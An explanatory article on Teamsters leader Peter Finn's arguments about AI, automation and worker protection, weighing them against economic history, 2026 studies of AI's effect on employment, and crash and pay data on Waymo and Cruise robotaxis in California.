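# Peter Finn on AI, Automation and Worker Protection

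## Who is Peter Finn, and what does he say about AI at work?

Peter Finn is an American labor leader who holds several offices in the International Brotherhood of Teamsters, a union of about 1.3 million drivers and warehouse, sanitation, public-sector and other workers in the United States and Canada. He speaks for the union on artificial intelligence in California, where it has campaigned since 2023 for a law that would require a human aboard every self-driving truck.

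Finn's base is Local 856 in the San Francisco Bay Area, where he started more than 20 years ago as a member and shop steward, representing colleagues to management. He became its secretary-treasurer and principal officer in 2013. According to the Teamsters' profile *Peter Finn*, the local has more than doubled under him, to over 17,000 members. Only some are drivers, because the local represents workers at airlines, hotels, hospitals, food processors, freight and package companies and public agencies.

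Finn is also president of Joint Council 7, which unites the Teamster locals of Northern California, the Central Valley and Northern Nevada. Jason Rabinowitz was still president in early 2023, and by April 2024 Finn was writing the president's report. The council had 18 locals and 100,000 members in spring 2025, according to its newspaper, *Joint Council 7 Teamster* (2025).

On March 22, 2022, Finn took the oath as Western Region vice president of the international union, the Teamsters organization as a whole. He now sits on its board as a vice president at-large, a seat tied to no region. Teamsters Local 633 lists him among the at-large vice presidents for the 2027–2032 term, which begins with an oath in March 2027. He also directs the union's national Public Services and Health Care Division, which has more than 250,000 members in city and county government, schools and universities, law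 enforcement, hospitals and blood banks.

Finn's newest office, co-chair of Teamsters California, bears most directly on AI. Joint Council 7 and its southern counterpart, Joint Council 42, launched the statewide public policy campaign in August 2025. According to *Board and Staff*, Joint Council 42 has 22 locals across Southern California, Southern Nevada, Hawaii and Guam. Its president at the time, Chris Griswold, was the other co-chair, and Victor Mineros has since succeeded him in both roles. At the launch, the Teamsters said the campaign spoke for 250,000 workers and wanted workers to drive the future, rather than corporations "seeking to replace jobs with artificial intelligence". The campaign began by interviewing candidates for endorsement, including candidates for governor, whom the union pressed for rules on how employers introduce AI. Finn's own launch statement was broader and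 promised a fight against "Big Tech greed" at the capitol and the ballot box.

### The regulators and the truck campaign

Three agencies come up repeatedly in the union's disputes over self-driving vehicles. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or deploy autonomous vehicles, which software can drive without a person in control, on the state's roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger service, so a company needs its license as well as the DMV's permit to carry paying riders in robotaxis. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls nationwide. Because freight trucks carry no passengers, the fight over them has mostly involved the DMV, the legislature and the governor.

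That fight began in early 2023 with Assembly Bill 316, which would have required autonomous vehicles weighing over 10,000 pounds to carry a trained human safety operator who could take control. The legislature passed that bill and a successor, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first in 2023 and the second in 2024. In April 2026 the DMV announced rules that allow driverless heavy trucks. In a joint statement published by the Teamsters, Finn and Mineros called the decision "reckless", said that such a large change should be left to the legislature, and threatened to sue. Teamsters California sued on August 5, 2026. According to the OECD's *Teamsters Sue California Over Autonomous Truck Regulations Citing Safety and Job Risks*, an AI-generated summary, the suit alleges that the DMV failed to properly assess and disclose the safety and economic risks. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute,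 a free-market think tank, attacked the union's approach as obstruction in *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026).

### The argument of the essay

Finn set out his general view in a short essay that was published under two titles with the same text. Joint Council 7 published it as *AI policy must put workers first*, and the Teamsters' Substack newsletter, Just Cause, ran it as *AI Policy and Implementation Must Be Worker First*. Neither version is dated. The newsletter version can be no older than December 2025, when the union launched Just Cause (*The Teamster Magazine*, 2026). The joint council's version may be older, but its wording dates from after the October 2024 Nobel announcement, because it calls the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson Nobel laureates.

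Finn expressed these ideas before Just Cause existed. At the 2023 rally for Assembly Bill 316, according to the Teamsters, he accused corporations of wanting to "outsource driver jobs to robots". In an October 2025 interview with Mills Rodrigo in *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (2025), he described acceptable technology in almost the same words as the essay.

Finn opens the essay by conceding that Teamsters do not oppose technology that improves a job, makes it less dangerous or "creates new jobs in the supply chain". They will fight employers who use new technology "to eliminate labor and increase their profits" at workers' expense. Here he objects to how machines are used, so the same machine might be welcome in one workplace and unwelcome in another. By the end, however, he describes the autonomous vehicle as a technology that by its nature eliminates good careers, whoever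 runs it. A legislator would have to choose between these positions, because restricting certain uses of a technology requires a different law from restricting the technology itself.

He then extends the term "outsourcing" to the replacement of working people by AI and automation, which he says is the most dangerous kind. Most people use the word for sending jobs overseas or handing them to contractors who undercut wages. The comparison would appeal to a union leader because members have fought outsourcing before, and because it holds a manager responsible for the decision, whereas talk of "technological innovation" can make job losses sound as if nobody chose them.

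The comparison between automation and outsourcing is looser as economics. When a company moves work to a cheaper contractor, the union can try to organize whoever now does the job, but software can't pay dues or strike. Another difference favors automation. Moving a job to a worse-paid worker may produce nothing new and only shift money from wages to profits, whereas a machine that does the work at lower real cost creates a gain that could be shared. In his interview with Mills Rodrigo, Finn objects to technology that corporations intend "simply to automate and eliminate labor costs" when they also keep the productivity gains from working people. Taken literally, that leaves room for a bargain in which automation goes ahead and workers get part of the proceeds. He did not say how large a part, or whether it would go to the drivers who lost their jobs or to workers in general.

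Finn does not trust chief executives to choose how AI enters the workplace, since "they will choose profit over people every time". He says the benefits of past technology went solely to the people who controlled its introduction, and he bases this claim on Acemoglu and Johnson's history of technology, *Power and Progress*. He reads the book as showing that workers gain when technology complements their work and gives them new tasks, and lose when business alone sets the direction. His wording is more absolute than his argument requires. He only needs to show that companies have a standing incentive to save on labor and will follow it too far unless somebody with power objects.

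Finn argues that the direction of technology is a choice, so unions, communities and legislators should make it. He asks elected officials to pass laws that put "responsible guardrails" on AI. He made the point again in the autumn of 2026, saying in *Unions split over data centers, AI* (Bomey, 2026) that "we have agency as people" and "get to decide" how to develop and implement the technology.

### What the essay leaves open

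Finn does not define the guardrails in the essay, and he names no bill, agency or standard that an employer would have to meet. He also does not mention software that monitors workers or recommends whom to discipline, though his union has backed state legislation on such systems. His objection to autonomous vehicles in the essay is entirely about jobs, although the danger they pose is a large part of his case against robotaxis elsewhere.

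The harder gap concerns tools that both help workers and replace them. Suppose a delivery company buys software that plans shorter routes. Drivers finish earlier and less tired, so the tool enhances their work. A year later the company covers the same addresses with nine drivers instead of ten. The essay offers at least three ways of judging the case, and they can give different answers. If the test is the employer's purpose, someone has to prove what management intended, and management probably wanted both results. Judging by the effect on jobs means waiting to see whether cheaper delivery brings in enough new business to rehire the tenth driver. If the test is who made the decision, the software is acceptable when the drivers bargained over it and suspect when they did not, however many jobs are lost.

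Finn avoids this difficulty with driverless vehicles, because their purpose is to remove the driver. They are also the only application of AI that the essay names. The effect of AI is less clear for many of the members he represents. Software that drafts clinical notes for a hospital or sorts benefit applications for a county would take over only some of an employee's tasks, at least at first.

He has said a little more about public services. In a column called "Outsourcing is bad business", on Joint Council 7's *President's Report* page, he treats privatizing public services and replacing jobs with AI as forms of outsourcing, and blames all of it on poor management. The column is probably later than the June 2025 statement that appears below it on the page. It extends his argument about outsourcing from trucking to government offices, where the motive cannot be shareholder profit and he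 would have to point to budget-cutting instead.

In spring 2025 Finn supported Assembly Bill 33, which would have required a human operator in any autonomous vehicle delivering goods to a home or business. In the joint council's newspaper, he accused technology companies of "complete disregard for the impact of AI on safety, jobs, and our communities". The same article cited a Tulchin Research poll that found 84 percent of California voters were concerned about AI and automation eliminating jobs, and 79 percent wanted a safety operator in self-driving trucks and delivery vehicles. The joint council was behind the poll, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures.

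### Where other unions stand

Finn's principles are close to those of the mainstream American labor movement. The AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 unions with nearly 15 million workers, has a program called the AFL-CIO Workers First Initiative on AI, which is almost the same name as his essay. Its statement of principles, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), agrees with Finn that technology can make work better and safer. It is more specific than he is about procedure, and says workers should have a say during research and development, at deployment, and in collective bargaining. DC 37, the New York City public employees' union, takes nearly the same position as Finn. In *Making AI Work for Labor* (2026), its political staff welcome AI as "a supportive tool" but oppose using it to eventually eliminate members' jobs.

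Unions disagree about how to respond to AI. The American Federation of Teachers partnered with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are putting $23 million over five years into AI training for teachers. Even so, its president, Randi Weingarten, asks Congress and the administration in Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) to make sure that human beings stay in charge, "not a robot and not a chatbot". Screenwriters and actors went on strike in 2023 and won contracts that set terms for how studios may use AI on scripts and digital likenesses.

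Jon Schleuss, president of the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA, says that the only meaningful guardrails come from bargaining. But Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) also reports that nearly 90 percent of the US workforce, some 130 million people, has no union representation. Contract clauses don't help these workers, so Finn's preference for legislation makes more sense. Legislation does carry a risk that a contract avoids, because a governor can veto a bill that both houses have passed.

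The widest split is over data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Electricians and plumbers build them, and Kenneth Cooper, president of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, has described AI's demand for power as part of a "historic opportunity" to grow the union. Bomey reports that the electrical workers, plumbers and other building trades have formed a partnership with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to oppose moratoriums on data center construction. Arria (2026) reports in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants instead support the effort in Congress to pause construction until federal safeguards exist.

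Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes this as a conflict that increasingly sets blue-collar workers against white-collar workers. The Teamsters don't fit that description well, because truck driving is blue-collar work that AI directly threatens. Arthur Wheaton, who directs labor studies at Cornell University's Buffalo Co-Lab, described the conflict more simply to Bomey: "One loses, the other might gain."

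Finn's own rule is hard to apply in that situation. New jobs in the supply chain count in a technology's favor, and a data center creates them for electricians, while the software it runs may take work from drivers and clerks. The essay does not mention data centers or give a way to weigh one union's new jobs against another's lost ones.

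## Does the economic history he cites support his argument?

Finn's main historical claim, that new technology does not raise wages by itself, accurately reflects his source, Acemoglu and Johnson's *Power and Progress* (2023). Acemoglu said in Pitchfork Economics' *Power, Progress and Technology with Daron Acemoglu* that they wrote the book as a "partial counterweight" to the belief that everyone will benefit as long as innovation continues. But the history supports Finn's stronger claims about wages and business less well.

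The two economists argue that workers gain when technology makes them more productive or creates new tasks for them, and when they have enough power to claim a share of the proceeds. One of their examples is American car manufacturing, where electrified factories made each worker much more productive and stronger unions helped workers get part of the gain.

The decades after the Second World War followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Acemoglu (2023) writes in *Technology and inequality in the past and the future* that harvesters, tractors and factory machines replaced a great deal of labor in those years. Wages still grew rapidly for workers at every level of education, because new tasks appeared in health care, education, offices and factories. Around 1980, industry began putting automation ahead of everything else. So the period that Finn's essay holds up as a model was also full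 of automation, but it differed from the years after 1980 in its supply of new work.

### How automation changes the demand for workers

Acemoglu and another economist, Pascual Restrepo, turned this history into a model that treats a job as a bundle of tasks. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) summarizes the model's two opposing forces. Machines take over tasks that people used to do (the displacement effect), and new tasks then appear that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect). Long-run employment depends on the balance between them.

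Productivity gains can also lead other industries to hire, because when a machine makes something cheaper, customers have money left to spend elsewhere. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) describes this spillover and adds that mismatched skills and other labor market frictions can slow it.

An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the saving matters. Suppose a region's 1,000 delivery drivers each cost their employer $300 a day, and the employer can replace them all with driverless vans. Assume that it passes the whole saving on to customers, who spend it on other goods and services, and that every $300 of this spending pays for one day's work.

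| Invented example | Van costing $294 a day | Van costing $120 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per van per day | $6 | $180 |
| Total saving per day | $6,000 | $180,000 |
| Driving jobs lost | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Jobs gained through customers' spending | 20 | 600 |
| Jobs that new tasks would have to supply | 980 | 400 |

Economists use the term "so-so automation" for replacing people at a gain as small as $6 a day. The cheaper van does far less damage to workers as a whole, although the same 1,000 drivers lose their jobs. Building and repairing vans would supply some of the missing work, and so would warehouses if cheaper delivery brought in more orders. But 600 is a generous figure, because part of any new spending goes to materials and profits, and an employer with few competitors could keep much of the saving.

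This is awkward for a union because, as the machine gets better, the case that it harms workers in general weakens while the harm to the drivers stays the same. Raising wages can also encourage automation. If a driver cost $290 a day, the employer would have no reason to buy the $294 van, but a raise to $300 would give it one. Acemoglu makes this point about the postwar years, writing that without new tasks, minimum wages and collective bargaining would not have created good jobs and would have pushed employers to automate more.

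### Where Finn goes further than the economists

In the essay on Teamsters Joint Council 7's website, Finn writes that leaving technology to big business "always results in a decline in real wages". The record is more mixed. Loungani (2023), in *Live Long and Prosper*, a review of the book for the International Monetary Fund, reports that the machines of the early Industrial Revolution failed to raise workers' incomes for almost a hundred years, which is a terrible result but not a decline. Average and median wages in the United States have also kept growing since the late 1970s, though much more slowly than before.

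British workers of the later nineteenth century are a counterexample to Finn's claim that the benefits went "solely" to those in control. According to Loungani, their wages rose by more than 120 percent between 1840 and 1900, while productivity rose by 90 percent. They had organized to demand better pay and conditions, which fits Finn's broader argument. Finn's own essay also contradicts "solely" by describing the postwar decades as a time of shared prosperity. Even since 1980, the benefits have also gone to many engineers, designers and consultants who had no say over how companies automated.

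Finn's claim that workers without college degrees have lost real wages since 1980 is better supported. Acemoglu writes that real earnings in the middle and at the bottom of the distribution have stagnated or even declined, while pay at the very top has continued to grow rapidly. "Stagnated or declined" is a weaker claim than Finn's, and people without degrees are a large and varied group, from high school dropouts to workers who left college a year early. Low-paid workers also did better in the tight labor markets of the late 2010s and the years after the pandemic, so describing the period since 1980 as a steady decline oversimplifies it.

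The cause of the stagnation matters more for Finn's case than its exact size. Acemoglu lists several causes besides automation. The minimum wage lost value, which mainly hurt people at the bottom. Unions lost power, which he considers at least as important. Imports from China bankrupted many American makers of textiles, clothing, furniture and toys. He concludes from his research that the turn toward automation mattered most, but he is ranking his own theory against its rivals.

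The causes are also hard to separate. Loungani quotes the book's description of globalization and automation as "synergistic, both driven by the same urge to cut labor costs". That supports Finn's treatment of automation as a form of outsourcing, but it also means a law on AI would deal with only part of what held wages down.

Government also influenced the direction of technology. In Acemoglu's account, it cut back the open-ended research funding that had led to new tasks, and tax policy came to favor machines over labor. Finn's essay blames corporations that acted "without proper checks and balances". A fuller version would include the legislators who changed the incentives, and Finn could then ask legislators today for more than restrictions on particular machines.

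### Objections to the book

Other economists accept much of this history but doubt the remedy. The economics writer Noah Smith says in Noahpinion's *Book review* that Acemoglu and Johnson failed to convince him that innovation needs to be steered away from automation.

One reason for doubt is that much new work has appeared without anyone planning it. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites an estimate by the economist David Autor and colleagues that about three in five US workers in 2018 had job titles that had appeared since 1940. Acemoglu uses the same kind of evidence but denies that new work arrives automatically. He credits the new work created after the war partly to antitrust enforcement and public research funding.

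The timing of new work is harder to fit to the book's account. If technology turned against workers around 1980, new kinds of jobs should have become scarcer afterwards. In Autor's data, job titles added during the 1980s made up only 3.8 percent of labor in 1990, which fits. But those added during the 1990s made up 11.4 percent in 2000, and those added over the next 18 years made up 9.9 percent in 2018, a much slower rate per decade. The economist Jeffrey Lin used different lists of occupations and found the opposite for the 1990s, with the share of workers in new jobs falling from 8.2 percent in 1990 to 4.4 percent in 2000.

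If economists with decades of census records cannot agree on when new work was plentiful, legislators who want to steer technology will struggle to predict which inventions will create it. But Acemoglu's history suggests that governments already steer technology through taxes and research budgets, whether they mean to or not. That is a good argument for changing the tax treatment of machines, but a weaker one for letting officials judge technologies one at a time.

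New work may also do little for people who lost their old jobs. Lin found it concentrated in dense places with many skilled workers, and Autor's share of new work among professionals was 74 percent, well above the average. A driver in the Central Valley could lose a job in the same year that a new occupation appears in San Francisco, and national employment figures would show no problem. Finn's argument is stronger here than in his claims about wages in general, because he represents drivers like this one.

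### What the 2026 studies found

The most detailed American evidence on AI and jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms with continuous data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up.

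They found no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and it rose by about 4 percent even in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment for young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. Employers had cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing more of them.

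One result bears directly on Finn's distinction between technology that helps workers and technology that replaces them. The researchers looked at how people used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for the tasks of each occupation. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly handed whole tasks to Claude. It did not fall in the same way where people mostly worked with Claude, and employment of workers in their forties rose slightly in those occupations.

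The study does not prove that AI caused the decline, as the researchers acknowledge. Jobs that AI can do were already following a different trend during the pandemic. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. In a national survey, the gap was 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data. The 2.2-point gap could be due to chance.

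Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose remote work as a rival explanation, because the jobs most exposed to AI are often ones people can do from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and still found a gap of about 15 points. A Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, supports their finding with separate government records. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI.

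French data show a similar change in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, combined administrative records of hires and departures with a survey of firms' AI use. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022 and March 2026, against 7.5 percent in the least exposed. Young people in exposed jobs also left less often, with endings of permanent contracts down 23 percent. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

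The Canadian evidence gives even less support for blaming AI. In January 2026, Mehdi and Frenette of Statistics Canada reported in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* that employment had generally grown since November 2022, whether or not AI could do the work. They could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and the trade dispute with the United States. MoneySense summarized a later Statistics Canada study of young people in the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more difficulty getting work in occupations highly exposed to AI, but it dates the rise in unemployment risk in those occupations to 2019, well before ChatGPT.

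### Do these findings apply to Teamsters?

The findings apply to some of Finn's members much better than to others. In the ranking that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, refuse collectors and people who move freight by hand are in the least exposed fifth of occupations. Truck drivers, delivery drivers and nurses are in the middle. Dispatchers, billing clerks and general office clerks are in the most exposed fifth, so the findings may well describe members who work in the offices of a county, a hospital or a freight company.

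The ranking is based on what a language model can do with text, so a truck driver's score reflects tasks such as paperwork, not whether software can steer the truck. Neither the absence of mass layoffs through June 2026 nor the fall in hiring of young accountants is therefore good evidence of whether drivers' jobs are safe. The payroll sample also has little data on the sectors where Teamsters work. Transportation and warehousing supplied 3.4 percent of its observations, and public administration accounted for 1.5 percent of its employment.

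Language models have spread more slowly in these industries too. *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026) reports that 21.1 percent of Canadian transportation and warehousing workers had used generative AI for work in the year before March 2026, compared with 35.9 percent of all workers.

For clerks and dispatchers, how jobs are lost matters as much as how many. Finn warns of machines that destroy existing jobs, while the American and French studies mostly found employers leaving entry-level jobs unfilled. A contract that forbids layoffs would not prevent that. The local could shrink even if every current member kept a job until retirement, and the people who lost out would never have joined the union.

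## Why does he call robotaxis a threat to both jobs and safety?

Finn says that robotaxis injure people and block emergency crews, that companies build them to eliminate jobs, and that California's regulators favor those companies. Crash data now contradict the claim about injuries, at least for Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The evidence for his claim about emergency crews is much stronger.

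### Cruise and the case against the regulators

In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to expand without limit in San Francisco. In a Teamsters statement, Finn called the ruling irresponsible. He said the commission had ignored nearly 70 safety incidents that the city had reported in the past year and had bypassed the city's fire chief. He wanted elected officials to make such decisions and urged them to pass Assembly Bill 316. That bill would have required a person on board only in heavy vehicles, so it would not have applied to robotaxis.

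Two months later another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her about 20 feet. Finn admitted that much was still unknown. He asked Cruise to release all its footage and the CPUC to grant the city's requests for limits on robotaxis. He argued in the Teamsters statement that a human operator could have avoided running the woman over and given her immediate help. He was right to press for the footage. NHTSA later imposed a consent order on Cruise for failing to report the crash fully, as Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger note in *Rise of the machines* (2026).

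The CPUC then halted Cruise's permit, and Finn demanded that one of its commissioners, John Reynolds, resign. Reynolds had been Cruise's lead attorney before his appointment and had not recused himself from the August vote. Finn said in the Teamsters statement (2023) that Reynolds "almost certainly had direct insight" into the company. Finn's complaint about the failure to recuse is fair, but one commissioner's old job does not show that the whole commission favored the industry.

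The CPUC's later record is mixed. In February 2024, a week after Waymo recalled its software over two crashes in Phoenix, the commission suspended the company's application to expand in Los Angeles and San Mateo counties. The Teamsters (2024) praised that decision. By June the CPUC had approved a wider expansion, and in another Teamsters statement Finn accused it of "loyalty to Big Tech". The CPUC has stopped one company and delayed another, so it is not simply doing what the industry wants, though it may still be too lenient.

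In October 2024 the Teamsters asked San Francisco's Ethics Commission to investigate Waymo. The union alleged that several Waymo employees, without registering as lobbyists, had met airport officials to seek permission for the company's cars to map the airport. Finn also objected to the cars being there at all, saying in the union's announcement that they "should be nowhere near an airport". Waymo later won clearance to expand there. An opinion piece in Underscore SF, *Waymo gets green light for SFO expansion*, argues that the expansion will hurt human drivers because airport trips are among their best paid.

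When General Motors stopped funding Cruise in December 2024, Finn took this as an admission that "robotaxis are not safe". Companies also abandon services that cost too much, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that robotaxis are dangerous. In the same statement from the Teamsters (2024), he asked the CPUC, the DMV and NHTSA to enforce their rules better and write new ones where needed. He also said that Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, threatened the livelihoods of Americans "who turn a key for a living".

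### A child in Santa Monica and a blackout in San Francisco

On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old crossing midblock near a Santa Monica elementary school. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. Petrow-Cohen reports in *California's Teamsters call for Waymo ban, saying driverless cars threaten safety* that the child ran out from behind a large SUV and that the car slowed from 17 miles per hour to 6 before contact. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, recorded minor injuries that did not require medical transport (NTSB).

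In early February, Finn and Victor Mineros asked the CPUC to suspend Waymo's license indefinitely. In their Teamsters statement, they made both objections in one sentence: "Robotaxis threaten workers' jobs and are now terrorizing our kids." The week before, Waymo had said that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

The board's preliminary findings are also fairly favorable to the car. The car braked heavily, and investigators found no evidence of speeding, according to Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026). Investigators are still examining how well self-driving software anticipates sudden movements by pedestrians. When NHTSA (2026) opened its own investigation, it noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver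 might have gone slower than 17 miles per hour there, and Waymo's statement about its model does not address this.

In March, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) filed a formal complaint accusing Waymo of carrying unaccompanied minors and asked the CPUC to suspend the company until it stopped (CPUC, 2026). The CPUC did not suspend Waymo. In August, according to the CPUC's *Staff Review and Disposition* (2026), the commission's staff approved another Waymo filing. The company had submitted it five days after the Santa Monica crash.

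A power outage in San Francisco in December 2025 strengthened Finn's case. It reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymos, and emergency workers who tried to reach robotaxi companies faced delays of up to 53 minutes. Those figures come from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. The union says the cars also delayed firefighters heading to the substation fire that caused the outage. Finn asked Petrow-Cohen to imagine people trying to evacuate after an earthquake among cars that "can't move at all".

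In March 2026 a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors compelled Waymo to testify about the outage. At a press conference before the hearing, Finn dismissed the company's "excuses" about blocked fire trucks and displaced workers, and called for "guardrails and accountability" (Teamsters (2026)) without saying which guardrails.

Locals of the firefighters' union and SEIU joined him there, which shows how the safety argument helps the Teamsters win support beyond drivers. A parent or a firefighter loses no pay when a taxi driver loses work, and might even welcome a cheaper ride, but both want children to be safe near schools and fire engines to get through. Quentin Booker, a sanitation driver and Teamster at the event, complained that autonomous vehicles interfere with the work itself by repeatedly disrupting routes and delaying garbage collection.

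### What the crash studies found

The most thorough recent study from outside Waymo is by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that auto insurers fund. They compared about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas. They left out freeways, where Waymo did not yet run driverless cars. Per mile, Waymo's cars were in 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police.

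To get that number, the researchers had to judge which crashes to count. Robotaxi companies had to report even light scrapes to NHTSA, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each company report and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted the doubtful cases against Waymo, which left 64 crashes.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers more than five times as many miles. The two sets of results agree closely on injuries.

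| | Insurers' study | Company data |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, through 2024 | 271.3 million, through June 2026 |
| Human drivers compared | All drivers in the same urban areas | Drivers in the same counties, weighted toward places where Waymo drives most |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | No separate rate | 95% fewer |
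| Crashes with pedestrians | One crash, too few to judge | 93% fewer with injuries |
| Crashes with cyclists | Three crashes, too few to judge | 86% fewer with injuries |

The insurers' injury figure is based on only 14 Waymo crashes. In another seven, nobody knew whether anyone had been hurt. Even if all seven had caused injuries, Waymo's injury rate would have been about 70 percent below the rate for human drivers.

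The choice of which human drivers to compare with Waymo's cars matters most in San Francisco, where Finn has fought hardest. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had only 35 percent fewer crashes than human drivers there, compared with 76 percent fewer in Phoenix. Their human group included drivers in Oakland and other nearby areas, while Waymo's cars stayed mostly in the city. Waymo instead uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for San Francisco, about five times the insurers' rate of 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's adjustment for unreported injuries, and much of the rest probably comes from the higher risk of driving on dense city streets. Waymo's comparison better matches where its cars drive, but Waymo chose the method. Its cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers by either standard.

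Some of the advantage comes from empty cars, since nearly half of the Waymos in the insurers' study had nobody inside to be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) looked at crashes across all robotaxi operators that were serious enough to compare with human ones. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 66 percent of the human ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44 percent when Jang counted only occupied cars. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. They cannot account for all of Waymo's advantage, because the company also reports 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard.

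Jang also found that when driverless cars were in rear-end crashes, they were usually the ones hit. They hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, while human drivers were as likely to hit as to be hit. This kind of comparison can include companies other than Waymo because it doesn't require mileage data, but it can't show whether their cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

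That is a serious gap, because no other company publishes the miles needed to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes by driverless Cruise cars but could not say whether that was many or few for the distance driven. Finn's warnings may have been correct about Cruise even though they look wrong about Waymo. Waymo also says it has not driven enough miles to give a separate result for deaths.

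The studies show that a Waymo is safer than the average driver on the same streets, but not whether it is safer than a sober, experienced taxi driver. The average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep, so it is a low standard for someone who represents professional drivers. Waymo acknowledges that no public data exist for a comparison with taxi or ride-hail drivers across a wide range of crashes.

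### What crash rates leave out

Good crash rates don't address Finn's complaint about the blackout. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine for half an hour may hit nothing and injure nobody directly, so it adds miles to the company's record without adding a crash. If someone in a burning house dies because of the delay, the crash statistics won't include that death.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo's cars kept illegally passing buses in Austin despite several attempts to fix the problem, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo driverless vehicles continues following latest collision with student*. In one Austin case, described by Land Line, a remote worker in Michigan wrongly answered "No" to a query from the car, which then drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and no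 crash occurred. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, but a software error can repeat across a whole fleet. Nobody has published the rate of violations per mile needed for a fair comparison.

Finn's preferred remedy, a person in the car, would help more with these problems than with crashes. Someone at the wheel during the blackout could have pulled over. It is harder for that person to prevent collisions, because watching a machine drive is dull. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that people who supervise partly automated cars get tired and trust the technology too much.

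### What has happened to drivers

The best figures on drivers' pay come from Gridwise, a company that collects data from ride-hail drivers, and they have become worse for drivers over time. In April 2025, Gridwise's chief executive said that drivers in robotaxi cities were taking as many trips as before, according to Axios' *What robotaxis will mean for Uber and Lyft drivers* (2025).

In later data, however, rideshare drivers' hourly pay fell by 6.9 percent in San Francisco and 4.7 percent in Los Angeles between July 2024 and July 2025, while it rose by 1 percent nationally, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. Quartz's *Autonomous vehicles disrupt rideshare economy* reports that trips per hour in five robotaxi areas were down 5.3 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025.

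These comparisons do not prove that robotaxis caused the decline. Waymo chose to start in a few large cities, whose ride-hail markets may differ from those in the rest of the country. Hourly pay also falls when more people sign up to drive, and Uber and Lyft were cutting bonuses at the same time. In San Francisco, employment at taxi and limousine firms grew by 7 percent in 2024, according to official data, though most Uber and Lyft drivers are contractors rather than employees of such firms. The evidence so far suggests lower earnings rather than mass unemployment.

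Finn's claim about motive is easier to accept. Uber paid its drivers $20.8 billion, including tips, in the second quarter of 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review, so a company that can do without drivers stands to save a great deal. A company can want both to save that money and to make cars safer, and the joint statement presents a consequence as the aim when it says technology companies "want to force millions of people into destitution."

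### Would the jobs objection survive safer cars?

Robotaxis would threaten jobs even if they were safe, because a driver who loses work to a safe robotaxi is no better off than one who loses it to a dangerous one. Better safety could even increase job losses, since regulators would have less reason to limit the fleet and more passengers would trust it.

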